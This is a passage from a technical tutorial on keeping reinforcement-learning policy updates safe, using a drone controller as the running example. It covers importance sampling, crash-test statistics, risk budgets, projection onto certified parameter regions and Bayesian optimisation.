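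Even so, with $m$ test flights and $\delta$ at 5%, the concentration inequality subtracts at least $8.6/(m-1)$ from the estimate. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of flights crash would therefore take more than 8,600 test flights, even if the candidate were identical to the old policy. The guarantee also assumes that the drone will behave as it did in the recorded flights, but a fading battery or a worn motor can change its behavior.

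### Why importance weights fail on long flights

The weight is a product with one factor per time step, so small differences between policies multiply. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, measure the damage with the effective sample size. This is roughly the number of flights with the candidate itself that would give an equally accurate estimate:

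$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

If an update shifts the mean command of a drone's Gaussian policy by $k\sigma$ at each of $T$ time steps, then $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{Tk^2}$. The table is calculated for 1,000 recorded flights and 50 commands a second. The larger shift in the table is the largest that a KL limit of 0.01 allows.

| Length of flight | Effective flights, mean shifted by 14% of $\sigma$ | Effective flights, mean shifted by 1.4% of $\sigma$ |
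|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 368 | 990 |
| 5 seconds | 7 | 951 |
| 10 seconds | 0.05 | 905 |

With the larger shift and 10-second flights, half the flights have a weight below 0.007 and only about 6% have a weight above 1. A handful of flights then determine the estimate, which is usually too low and occasionally much too high. An update small enough for TRPO to allow can therefore be impossible to test from old data.

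The lower bound from Metelli and colleagues shows when a test becomes useless. With returns between 0 and 1, $\delta$ at 5% and the larger shift, the safety margin is about 0.23 for 1,000 one-second flights. For five-second flights it is about 1.7, which is more than the whole range of returns, so no candidate could pass. Metelli and colleagues maximise this bound instead of the weighted estimate, because maximising the estimate would favour policies that repeat whichever recorded flight happened to have the highest return.

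The variance of the weights is also infinite if an update increases $\sigma$ by about 41% or more. Engineers cannot use the weights to test a policy that will fly without random actions, because the old policy had zero probability of choosing exactly those commands.

One possible way to reduce the variance of the estimate is to weight each reward only by the actions that came before it. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, for runs of finite length, this reduces the variance under certain conditions but not always. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a result that, under some assumptions, the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows at least exponentially with the length of the run.

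Another remedy combines the weights with a learned prediction of the return, so the weights only need to correct the prediction's errors. In a Mountain Car test, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports much larger improvements with this method than with plain importance sampling, mainly because plain importance sampling could not validate policies that differed much from the current one.

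A looser test approves more updates but can let unsafe ones through. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compared several error limits for high-confidence policy improvement. The loosest, $\delta = 1$, gave the best average return but was very unsafe on small datasets. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) still uses the same basic design. It splits the data, calculates a lower bound on the candidate's improvement over the existing policy, and keeps the existing policy if the bound is too low.

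### Testing in a learned model

With a model of the machine, the program can simulate the candidate policy's own actions, so it doesn't need importance weights. *SafePILCO* (Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues, 2020) presents software that learns such a model and tests each candidate in it. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is.

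The program predicts a rollout one step at a time. At each step the predicted state is a bell curve, and $q_t$ is the share of that curve that lies within the safety limits. Multiplying the shares gives an approximate probability that the whole rollout stays safe:

$$Q(\theta) \approx \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

To keep the total risk of a 25-step rollout at 5%, the risk per step can be only about 0.2%. This figure comes from multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe, as if the steps were independent. A drone that is too low at one moment is likely to be too low at the next, so this calculation will often overstate the total risk.

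The program then looks for parameters that maximise

$$J(\theta) = R(\theta) + \xi\, Q(\theta)$$

where $R$ is the predicted return and $\xi$ sets how much safety counts. The best policy by this measure can still be too dangerous if $\xi$ is small. Before the machine runs it, the program compares the predicted risk, $1-Q$, with a fixed threshold. If the risk is too high, the program blocks the policy, multiplies $\xi$ by a constant greater than 1 and optimises again. If the risk is far below the threshold, the program runs the policy but lowers $\xi$, so that the next search gives more weight to performance. This spares the engineer from having to guess the right penalty in advance, which Mestres and colleagues found so difficult with PPO.

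Polymenakos and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, with ten training runs each. The last two columns give averages per training run.

| Task | Highest allowed risk per rollout | Maximum rollouts | Blocked rollouts | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction ahead of another car | 5% | 8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Heating two rooms | 5% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimming with limited joint angles | 20% | 12 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

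On the junction task, the program blocked some policies and the cars never collided. On the heating task, the check never blocked a policy, so the result is little evidence of how well the check works. For the swimmer, the reported average and spread match one violation in each of four of the ten training runs. A 20% risk in each of 12 rollouts would have allowed an average of 2.4 violations per run, so the violations were well within a loose limit.

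The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned model. A model trained on flights with a full battery would predict that the example drone hovers safely at $k_p = 2$, but the drone sinks to the floor when its thrust falls short. The Gaussian process also assumes that motion changes smoothly, which is false when a drone touches the floor or clips a wall. It assumes that the sensors measure the full state, and its single bell curve can't represent a flight that might go either left or right around an obstacle.

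The program builds its first model from a few rollouts of random actions, five in the junction task, and no safety check applies to them. On a real drone, a human pilot or a trusted controller would have to collect this first batch.

### Testing what the next update could do

A candidate policy that flies well can still be one update away from crashing. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues measured this danger in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023). They made many alternative updates to the same policy, each using a different random batch of data, and ran each resulting policy once in a simulator. The returns from these runs form the post-update return distribution, which shows how much the outcome of the next update depends on luck and can reveal the cliffs in the return near a policy.

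Rahn and colleagues took 600 policies from training runs with PPO, TD3 and SAC, and made 1,000 separate updates to each. The simulated robots always started from the same state and took no random actions, so only the updates could cause differences in return. An update counted as a failure if it brought the return below half its most common value for that policy. Many policies had at least one failure, and for some, failures reached roughly 10% of updates. Policies with similar average returns could have very different failure rates. For example, one hopping robot had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update, while another had a slower, upright gait that rarely failed.

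A policy that failed usually collected rewards at the same rate as a successful one until the robot made a single misstep. A two-legged walker then fell over, and HalfCheetah got stuck in a position where it earned almost no reward. A test that stops before the misstep would therefore not detect the failure.

Rahn and colleagues turned the measurement into a screening rule. For each proposed update, the program estimates the post-update return distributions of the current policy and the candidate. It then averages the worst 10% of returns in each distribution, a quantity called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If the candidate's CVaR is too far below the current policy's, the program rejects the candidate and restores the old networks and stored data.

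Suppose that 90% of the possible updates to one policy lead to a return of 100 and the rest lead to 10. The average is 91, but the CVaR is 10. If every update to a second policy leads to a return of 88, its average and CVaR are both 88, so the rule selects the second policy despite its lower average. Counting failures alone would be a poor rule, because a policy that always scores badly can't get much worse and so would record few failures.

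Over 40 gradient steps, TD3 with this rule reduced the failure rate more than TD3 without it. But if each distribution takes 1,000 samples, a single decision requires 2,000 updates and 2,000 rollouts. Many of those rollouts may crash, so the method should be used in a simulator. If one update in 1,000 leads to a failure, even 1,000 samples would miss it about 37% of the time.

Jabs and colleagues looked for a substitute that takes less computation and needs no trial updates during training. They replaced PPO's critic with one that predicts the whole distribution of future returns instead of only its average. They then subtracted a penalty from the advantage, based either on the distribution's kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are, or on its skewness, which measures how lopsided it is. The table gives the standard deviation of returns after an update, averaged over ten training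 runs, and a smaller number means the outcome depends less on chance.

| Robot | PPO | PPO with CVaR rejection | New critic, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by about 75% on two robots but increased it by more than half on HalfCheetah. CVaR rejection reduced the spread modestly on three robots but also increased it on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that ordinary PPO is already stable when its critic closely tracks the real returns, which it did best on HalfCheetah, but four tasks are too few to confirm this.

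It is also unclear how the penalty works. In the published formula, it depends on the state but not on the action, so subtracting it shouldn't change the average gradient, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't. It may work by changing the noise in the gradient, or through PPO's clipping and repeated passes over the data. Unlike a test, a penalty also can't stop a particular bad update.

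### How many crash-free flights are enough

Some algorithms run each policy and save the best one. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) holds the policy fixed for several assessment episodes before training continues. The policy replaces the saved one, called the checkpoint, if its worst episode scores higher than the checkpoint's worst episode. Using the worst result instead of the average penalises unstable policies and lets the assessment stop as soon as one episode falls short. When training ends, the user gets the checkpoint, even if later updates made the policy worse. A drone would still have to fly every candidate policy, so checkpoints do not prevent crashes during training.

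Fujimoto and colleagues found that they could use 20 or more assessment episodes without harming the final policy. That is enough to expose a policy that fails often, but not one that crashes rarely. If the crash probability is $p$, $n$ independent flights all end safely with probability $(1-p)^n$. A drone with a 14% chance of crashing on each flight would still complete 20 flights without a crash about 5% of the time.

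To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 0.1%, the test must be long enough that a policy with a crash rate of exactly 0.1% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

The candidate therefore needs 2,995 crash-free flights. On a real drone, these would take more than eight hours at ten seconds each, not counting battery changes. A fast simulator can run them in far less time, but the result applies only to the simulated drone. The flights also have to be independent and cover the conditions the drone will meet, so 2,995 flights in still air would not test how it handles gusts. The same arithmetic limits what release tests for chat models can show about rare failures.

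Most acceptable policies would fail this test. A candidate that crashes in 0.05% of flights, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 flights without a crash. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to crash less than once in 58,000 flights. Allowing one crash gives acceptable policies a better chance of passing but lengthens the test to about 4,740 flights. The engineer must choose the number of flights and allowed crashes beforehand, because extending a fixed-length test after a crash until the policy passes invalidates the 95% confidence level.

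### Sharing a risk budget over many updates

The 5% applies to a single test, and the risk of approving a bad policy builds up over many updates. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that repeating their test $k$ times gave a total error probability of at most $2\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to $k\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 tests, so it no longer limits the risk.

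The simplest solution is to split the 5% equally among the updates. With 100 updates, each test gets an error allowance of 0.05%, which raises the number of crash-free flights required from 2,995 to about 7,600. The increase is only about 2.5-fold because test length grows logarithmically as the allowance shrinks. All 100 tests together take about 760,000 flights, or 88 days at ten seconds each. Even a candidate whose crash rate is half the allowed maximum now passes only 2% of the time.

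An engineer who doesn't know how many updates there will be can use a shrinking allowance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, study programs that repeatedly modify themselves, and give the $k$th test an allowance of

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These allowances never add up to more than $\delta$, however long training continues. In the drone example, the first test would take about 3,690 crash-free flights and the hundredth about 12,200. The first 100 tests would take a little over a million flights, about a third more than if $\delta$ were split equally among them. Failed and interrupted tests must count towards $k$, or the program could keep retrying with the same allowance. The program must also be unable to alter the test.

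In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, which had no such budget, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method over 40 rounds and decided whether to keep each change by comparing results on eight examples. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, it adopted at least one change that brought no improvement.

A shrinking allowance can eventually stop learning. If every test were fixed at 7,600 flights, even a perfect record would be too short to pass from the tenth test onwards. More generally, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that, in its model, if the allowance shrinks like $n^{-p}$ with $p > 1$, a test can't keep the expected number of wrong approvals finite while letting the expected number of good updates approved grow without limit. Longer tests can distinguish safe from unsafe updates better, but they require more flights.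 *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which uses the same kind of shrinking allowance, acknowledges that its test may reject changes indefinitely.

It can be better to make fewer updates. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, plan in advance which of a series of newly trained policies to deploy. They call an update harmful if the new policy performs worse on average than the one it replaces, and they keep the expected number of harmful updates within a budget, $\varepsilon$. They use past training histories to estimate how well each policy is likely to perform and how often each possible switch is harmful.

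Suppose switching from the first policy to the second carries a 10% risk of harm, as does switching from the second to the third. Switching directly from the first to the third might carry a risk of only 2%, because the average improvement is larger. The direct switch uses 0.02 of the risk budget instead of 0.2, but it keeps the first policy in use for longer. A schedule is a path through the possible switches, each with a benefit and a risk. Zhou and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds the best long path from the best shorter ones, to find the most valuable path within the budget.

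The best schedule divides the risk unequally among updates. In their approximate theory for long training periods, halving the rate of improvement makes the best wait between updates about four times as long and the risk allowed for each update about eight times as large. With 60 possible update times, cutting the total risk budget $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the waits by only about 36%, according to the leading term of their formula.

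In a simulated task with fast, reliable improvement and a budget of 0.01, the method captured 82% of the benefit of updating at every opportunity, while updating at fixed intervals captured 53%. Across all the tests, a method that adapted its update times but split the risk equally among updates was never more than 6 percentage points behind. Equal shares are therefore a reasonable choice for an engineer who can't estimate how the risk changes during training.

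The method's risk estimates can be too low. The simulated tests used 400 training histories, so a policy switch that did no harm in any of them counts as risk-free, although its true risk could be as high as 0.75%, which is most of a 1% risk budget. The method also counts slight and disastrous losses of performance as the same kind of harm, so a drone would need a separate limit on crashes. And it assumes that the choice of policy doesn't affect the data used to train later policies, which is false for a drone that learns from its own flights.

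## Keeping updates inside a region certified as safe

If a test can only accept or reject a candidate policy, a rejection discards the whole update, even when a small correction would have made it safe. Projection makes that correction by replacing the proposed parameters with the nearest ones that meet the safety condition, so the drone can still learn something from the flights used to compute the unsafe update.

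### Moving an update to the nearest safe point

The height-holding drone's two gains can be plotted with $k_p$ on the horizontal axis and $k_d$ on the vertical axis. With a motor lag of 0.1 seconds, the drone is stable when $k_p$ is between 0 and $10k_d$, so the line $k_p = 10k_d$ separates the stable settings from those that are too aggressive. An engineer who wants a safety margin might require $k_p \le 9k_d$.

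Suppose the gains are $k_p = 4$ and $k_d = 0.5$, and an update proposes raising $k_p$ to 6, which breaks the rule. Moving the proposed gains at right angles to the line, the shortest way back to the permitted side, gives about $k_p = 5.98$ and $k_d = 0.66$. The projected update keeps nearly all of the increase in $k_p$ and adds enough damping to make it safe. Shortening the step instead would have stopped $k_p$ at 4.5.

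The nearest point depends on how the engineer measures distance. If a change in $k_d$ counted ten times as much as the same change in $k_p$, the projection would end at about 5.17 and 0.57.

Projection is simplest when the safe region is convex and contains the current parameters. The proposed parameters then have only one nearest safe point, and the corrected step is never longer than the original. Unless the correction shrinks the step to zero, the two steps also point less than 90 degrees apart. The safe region of the earlier two-weight network, whose gain is $k_p = wv$, isn't convex. If an update proposes weights of $(5, 5)$, the nearest safe points are $(3.62, 1.38)$ and $(1.38, 3.62)$, which are equally close and both on the edge of the region.

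Nobody can determine the boundary of the safe region for a large network, so practical methods project the updated parameters onto a simpler convex region that should lie inside it.

Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015) used an early version of this method in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* to train a single learner on a series of related control tasks. Each round began with an ordinary policy-gradient step, which they warned "can lead to policy parameters in unsafe regions". The program then projected the result onto a flat-sided region defined by linear limits, $A\theta \le b$, that the researchers had written in advance for each task.

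On simulated quadrotors, this learner met the limits after one observation of a task, where an observation is a batch of flights. Two learners without projection needed 545 and 510 observations on average. Those two ignored the limits, so the comparison mostly confirms that the projection worked as designed. It doesn't test whether parameters inside the limits were safe to fly.

### Finding the region with test runs

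Cao and colleagues designed a method, SCPO, for cases where nobody knows the limits in advance. It starts from a backup controller, a simple controller that engineers have already shown to be stable from a known range of states. A neural network, $\phi_\theta$, adds a correction to the backup's command:

$$\pi_\theta(s) = \pi_{\text{backup}}(s) + \phi_\theta(s)$$

The weights in the network's last layer start at zero, so the network outputs zero in every state and the machine behaves as it would with the backup alone. Training then changes these weights, but very close to the target the program uses only the backup, so the machine can still come to rest there.

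The engineer chooses a set of test scenarios and one or more safety measures, each of which must be zero or less. Suppose the drone, hovering at 1 metre, must never drop below 0.5 metres. A suitable measure is $g = 0.5 - h_{\min}$, where $h_{\min}$ is the drone's lowest height in the test.

Each round starts with an ordinary gradient step, called the raw update, which the program shortens if it exceeds a fixed length. The program then runs the policy that this update would produce and records the safety measures. In this example, the drone's lowest height is 0.8 metres with the current parameters, so $g = -0.3$. With the raw update, its lowest height is 0.2 metres, so $g = 0.3$ and that policy fails.

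If $g$ changed in a straight line, half of the update would bring it exactly to zero. But $g$ may curve, so SCPO adds an allowance. It assumes that $g$ differs from a straight-line approximation by at most $\frac{\ell}{2}x^2$ at a distance $x$ from the current parameters. When the raw update, of length $x$, is the only one the program has tested, the fraction $\xi$ that it can take must satisfy

$$(1-\xi)\,g_{\text{now}} + \xi\,g_{\text{raw}} + \frac{\ell x^2}{2}\left(\xi^2 + \xi\right) \le 0$$

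The $\xi^2$ term allows for curvature along the new step, and the $\xi$ term allows for error in the slope, which the program has to estimate from a single test some distance away. If $\ell x^2/2$ is 0.1, the largest permitted fraction is 0.41 instead of 0.5.

The program stores several recent updates with their test results and searches for the combination that comes closest to the raw update while meeting every condition. This lets it change the direction of an update as well as shorten it. For example, if a recent update raised $k_d$ and made the drone steadier, the program can mix some of that update into the new one. The search remains manageable for large networks because it has one unknown per stored update, regardless of the number of weights.

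The permitted region is convex. If the exact gradient of each safety measure were known, each condition would confine the new parameters to a ball, and several conditions would confine them to the overlap of their balls. The region the program computes from its stored tests always lies inside this overlap.

The program may shorten the projected step further so that the training loss falls. It then runs the projected policy in the same scenarios. If that policy fails, perhaps because the drone dips to 0.48 metres, the program multiplies $\ell$ by a fixed factor and projects again. Doubling $\ell$ in this example would cut the fraction from 0.41 to 0.35. The program replaces the old parameters only after the new policy passes.

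### Why each policy should be safe

The safety argument works by induction. The first policy is safe because it is identical to the backup. If the current policy is safe, the parameters can stay unchanged, so the projection has a solution. The program accepts a different policy only if it passes the tests. Every policy is therefore safe, however long training continues.

This argument depends on which scenarios are tested. The proof of stability requires the controller to behave well from every state in a region, but the program checks only a finite set of scenarios. A drone that recovers from a 0.25-metre disturbance may not recover from a 0.4-metre one. Cao and colleagues leave how to choose the best scenarios to future work.

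They also assume that the machine responds exactly the same way each time, so one run per scenario is enough. A drone in gusty air would need many runs per scenario, and thousands if crashes must be very rare.

The smoothness constant, $\ell$, is a less serious weakness. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a neural network, so the program starts with an estimate based on the steepest change among the updates it has tested. If the estimate is too low, the projection may produce an unsafe policy, but the final test should reject it if the scenarios are good enough. An estimate that is too high makes the steps shorter than necessary.

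The tests themselves can cause crashes. SCPO runs the raw update before correcting it, and may then run several projected policies that also fail. In the example, the program detected that the raw update was unsafe only after the drone dropped to 0.2 metres. For a machine that can crash, these tests should be run in a simulator, and any error in the simulator weakens the guarantee.

Cao and colleagues tried SCPO on two small problems. In the first, a network learned to copy a wavy curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, although the curve went outside those limits. The program checked the limits at 64 evenly spaced points. The network followed the curve within the limits and levelled off when it reached them. When the researchers replaced the projection with a penalty, the output exceeded the limits.

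In the second problem, a network controlling the simple mass started from a stable backup and learned to imitate the aggressive, noisy controller described earlier. With SCPO, the network moved towards this harmful expert's behaviour but could still bring the mass to rest from the states that the backup could handle.

Neither experiment used a policy gradient or a drone. A policy-gradient step could serve as the raw update, since the projection doesn't depend on how the step was computed. But the proof that each update improves the training objective assumes an exact gradient, and the gradients measured on simulated robots were far from exact.

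### Certifying a box of parameters

*SafeAdapt* certifies parameters as safe by calculation, so it needs no test runs of unsafe candidates. It is designed for an agent that has learned one task safely and must adapt to a second without forgetting how to be safe on the first.

The calculation uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each weight with a range and computes the range of possible results. In the two-weight network, if both weights lie between 1.9 and 2.1, the gain must lie between 3.61 and 4.41, so every such network keeps the drone stable. If the ranges widen to 1.7–2.3, the gain can reach 5.29 and the certificate fails. The largest equal-sided box that can be certified around weights of 2 and 2 allows each weight to change by just under 0.236 in either direction.

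The sides of the box can have different lengths. The method searches for the box with the largest volume, which gives sensitive parameters less room to change. For weights of 10 and 0.4, the largest box lets the first weight move by 1.18 but the second by only 0.047, because the same change in the second affects the gain much more.

In a deeper network, the program calculates ranges one layer at a time. The final range always includes every possible output, but it can be much too wide. For example, a number minus itself is zero, but if the number lies between 1.7 and 2.3, interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, which limits the size of the box that can be certified.

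The published method applies to agents that choose from a short list of actions. For each state, an engineer first labels as unsafe every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The agent always takes the most probable action, so the policy is safe if that action is safe in every state where an unsafe one is available.

This is a yes-or-no condition, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The method therefore uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions, the agent is certain to choose one of them when

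$$\sum_{a\ \text{safe}} \pi_\theta(a \mid s) > \frac{M}{M+1}$$

With two safe actions and one unsafe action, the threshold for the total probability of the safe actions is two-thirds. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability of more than a third and the unsafe action has less than a third, so the agent chooses a safe action. Below it, an update can raise the safe total and still make the agent's choice unsafe. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the agent chooses a safe action. If an update changes these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the agent chooses the unsafe action.

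Once the program has certified a box, it trains the agent on the new task with PPO. After every update, it clips each parameter to its range. This projects the parameters onto the nearest point in the box and takes almost no computation.

The main experiment used Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The agent first learned a safe route on a 4×4 grid and then trained on a second grid with the holes in different places. The researchers compared *SafeAdapt* with ordinary PPO fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the first task. The table gives the results on the original grid after training on the second, averaged over 10 random seeds.

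| Method | Share of dangerous states with a safe choice | Share of runs that stayed safe | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| *SafeAdapt* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With all three methods, the agent reached the goal on the new grid every time. After ordinary fine-tuning, it still made a safe choice in 88% of the dangerous states on the original grid, but one bad choice on its route was enough to make it fall into a hole.

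Poisoned Apple, a second game in which an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, gave weaker evidence. Only agents updated with *SafeAdapt* still chose a safe action in every dangerous state, but the routes agents took on the original task were safe with all three methods. The certificate did not preserve skill on that task, where the average reward with *SafeAdapt* fell from 1.96 to 0.91, exactly as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

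The guarantee covers only the original task, so the agent can still fall into holes on the new grid while it learns. The guarantee also holds only if the agent always takes its most probable action. PPO samples actions at random during training, so an agent with a certified policy can occasionally take a dangerous one.

The biggest obstacle to using the method on a drone is its need for a finite list of states and actions. A quadrotor's motion takes 12 numbers to describe, and dividing each into just 20 levels gives about 4 quadrillion states. The labels also reflect only what can happen in the next step. A drone falling fast a metre above the floor may be certain to crash, even though no command would make it hit the floor in the next fiftieth of a second. An engineer would have to label such states as unsafe too.

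### Recovering from an unsafe policy

SCPO and *SafeAdapt* both need a safe policy to start from. RSGF-RL, the method in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025), can also bring an unsafe policy back within its safety limits.

RSGF-RL treats safety as a limit on average cost. Let $c(\theta)$ be the average cost minus its limit, so that a negative value is safe. For each update, the program looks for the direction $\xi$ closest to the gradient of the return that satisfies

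$$\alpha\,c(\theta) + \langle \nabla c(\theta),\, \xi\rangle + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi\rVert^2 \le 0$$

It then adds $h\,\xi$ to the parameters, where $h$ is the step size. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the policy can use up its remaining margin. The constant $\beta$ imposes stricter requirements on longer steps, which protects against curvature and errors in the estimates.

In the earlier example with an average cost of 4 and a limit of 5, CPO would let $k_p$ rise by 0.1, which would bring the average cost to the limit. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1 and $h$ at 0.5, RSGF-RL would let it rise by 0.05, which uses half the margin. The next update could use half of the remaining margin.

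If the cost were 6 instead of 4, $c$ would be positive, and only directions that lower the cost would satisfy the condition. The next update would reduce $k_p$ by at least 0.05 and bring the cost down to about 5.5. With these numbers, though, recovery would not be possible if the cost were more than 50 above its limit, because no direction would satisfy the condition.

The program must estimate the cost and its gradient from flights. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés proved that, with enough flights, updating a policy that appears safe produces another safe policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$ for each cost limit. The same guarantee applies to restoring an unsafe policy to safety in one update, but only if the violation is small enough. The risk adds up across updates, so keeping the total chance of a violation to at most 5% over 1,000 updates with one cost limit requires a $\delta$ of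 0.000025.

For flights of about 50 steps, with a cost of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.98, the proof requires about 760,000 flights to estimate the cost when the margin for error is 0.1, even with $\delta$ at 5%. The gradient estimate has a separate requirement, which grows with the number of parameters. The step size $h$ must also be less than $\beta/L$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant of the cost. If $L$ were 2 million, as in the earlier bell-curve example, and $\beta$ were 1, $h$ would have to be below 0.0000005.

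The experiments used far less data than this. In each round of training, a simulated robot made 100 new runs across a room with obstacles, and a simulated cart made 30 attempts to balance a pole near a wall. The versions of RSGF-RL that reuse data split the cart's 30 attempts between two updates. On average over five training runs, RSGF-RL earned more reward than CPO on both tasks. It stayed within the cost limit, or returned to it after an unsafe start in the room. CPO also stayed within the limit on the cart task.

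The version that learned fastest reused some runs from the previous policy and clipped their importance weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping makes the estimates less noisy but also biases them, and the proof assumes unbiased estimates, so it doesn't cover this version. The results are still good evidence that the method works in simulation.

RSGF-RL has one clear advantage over SCPO for a real machine, because it calculates the safe direction from recorded flights. The drone therefore flies only the policies that the program adopts, never a raw update.

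### Letting the network choose among safe gains

Another approach is to build the controller so that no setting of the network's weights is unsafe. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* does this for a simulated quadcopter, whose network can only switch among safe gains prepared in advance. The network's weights can therefore change freely, and the updates need no projection.

The quadcopter results described earlier came from policies that made some or all of their choices at random. When the trained network made every choice, the average reward was higher, at about −1,873, and the quadcopter changed gains about 27 times in a 10-second flight instead of 987. None of the 160 flights, 40 with this policy and 40 with each of the three more random ones, ended unsafely. The steepest pitch angle was about 18 degrees with the trained policy and 19 degrees with fully random choices.

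On their own, 40 safe flights can't rule out a crash rate of up to about 7% with 95% confidence. The case for safety therefore depends mainly on the design of the gains. But the proof uses a separate Lyapunov function for each set of gains, so it doesn't fully cover switching between them.

With $k_d$ at 0.5, the height-holding drone is stable at a $k_p$ of 1 and at a $k_p$ of 4, but switching between them can make it unstable. If it uses 4 whenever it is moving towards its target and 1 whenever it is moving away, it picks up speed on the way in and brakes too gently on the way out, so each swing is larger than the last. The quadcopter program makes such patterns less likely by holding each choice for a minimum time. The multicopter method described earlier rules them out with a single Lyapunov function that all the gains share.

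The quadcopter's network learned with DQN, but a policy-gradient network could choose from the same list, and its updates would be safe for the same reason.

### When the best policy is outside the region

A certified region usually leaves out many safe policies, and the best one may be among them. The box around weights of 2 and 2 contains gains from about 3.1 to 5. If the drone flies best at a gain of 2.5, training can't reach that setting, even though it is stable. The box excludes it because the box must be symmetric about its starting point, so an unsafe boundary on one side also limits movement on the other.

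An engineer could let the policy move to the edge of the box and then certify a new box there. For the drone, a second box centred on the lowest corner of the first would reach down to a gain of about 1.7. *SafeAdapt* uses a single box throughout training on the new task. SCPO draws a new region after every update, so the policy can move further from its starting point, but each region requires new tests.

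SCPO's corrected steps combine recent updates, so if none of those updates points along the boundary of the safe region, the program can't follow the boundary to a better policy. Cao and colleagues call this conservatism a main limitation of their method. Small steps from one safe policy to the next also can't reach a safe region separated by an unsafe gap. SafeOpt, which enlarges a safe set as flight data come in, can reduce the performance lost by starting with a small safe region.

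The certification rules are also conservative. *SafeAdapt* applies the strictest threshold to every state. If one state in a game with four moves has three safe moves, the threshold is 75% everywhere. In a state with only one safe move, the policy must then give that move a probability above 75%, although 30% could be enough to make it the most probable choice.

Nobody has measured well how much keeping updates inside the box reduces performance. On Frozen Lake, the box made no difference to performance on the new 4×4 grid and lowered it modestly on an 8×8 grid. But the network's input included a label for the current task, so it could learn different behaviour for each grid. A drone controller without such a label might have to behave the same way on a normal flight and a flight with a heavy load. *SafeAdapt* notes that its proof doesn't guarantee that the box contains a policy capable of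 either task, and leaves a study of the box's size to future work.

A certified region can also become unsafe when the machine changes. In the earlier example of worn motors, the highest stable gain fell to 2.5, so every gain in the original box would make the drone unstable. Projection would keep the drone at unstable gains until the engineer measured the new lag and certified a new region.

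## Finding safe parameters by flying a real drone

An engineer who can't calculate a safe region in advance can build one up from flight data. The drone starts at a setting that already flies safely, and each flight provides evidence about nearby settings. If the drone flies well with a gain of 2, it will probably fly well at 2.1, but that flight is weak evidence about a gain of 4. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of the flights so far to predict how well each untried setting would perform and estimate how uncertain that prediction is, then uses both to choose the next setting to test.

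### Predicting how an untried setting will fly

The model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the score of a whole flight directly from the controller's parameters, so the engineer doesn't need a model of the drone's physics. SafePILCO also uses a Gaussian process, but to predict a machine's next state.

Before the first flight, the model gives every setting the same prediction, for example a score of 0 with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$. It also assumes that similar settings earn similar scores. A function called the kernel specifies how closely the scores of two settings are related:

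$$k(\theta, \theta') = \sigma_0^2\,\big(1 + \sqrt{3}\,r\big)\,e^{-\sqrt{3}\,r}$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the settings divided by a length scale that the engineer chooses. A short length scale means the score may change quickly with the parameters, so each flight gives information about a smaller range of settings. This formula is a Matérn kernel, the most common choice for safe searches according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of 110 hardware studies.

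After some flights with scores $y$, the predicted score $\mu$ and its standard deviation $s$ are

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(\theta) = \sigma_0^2 - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}$$

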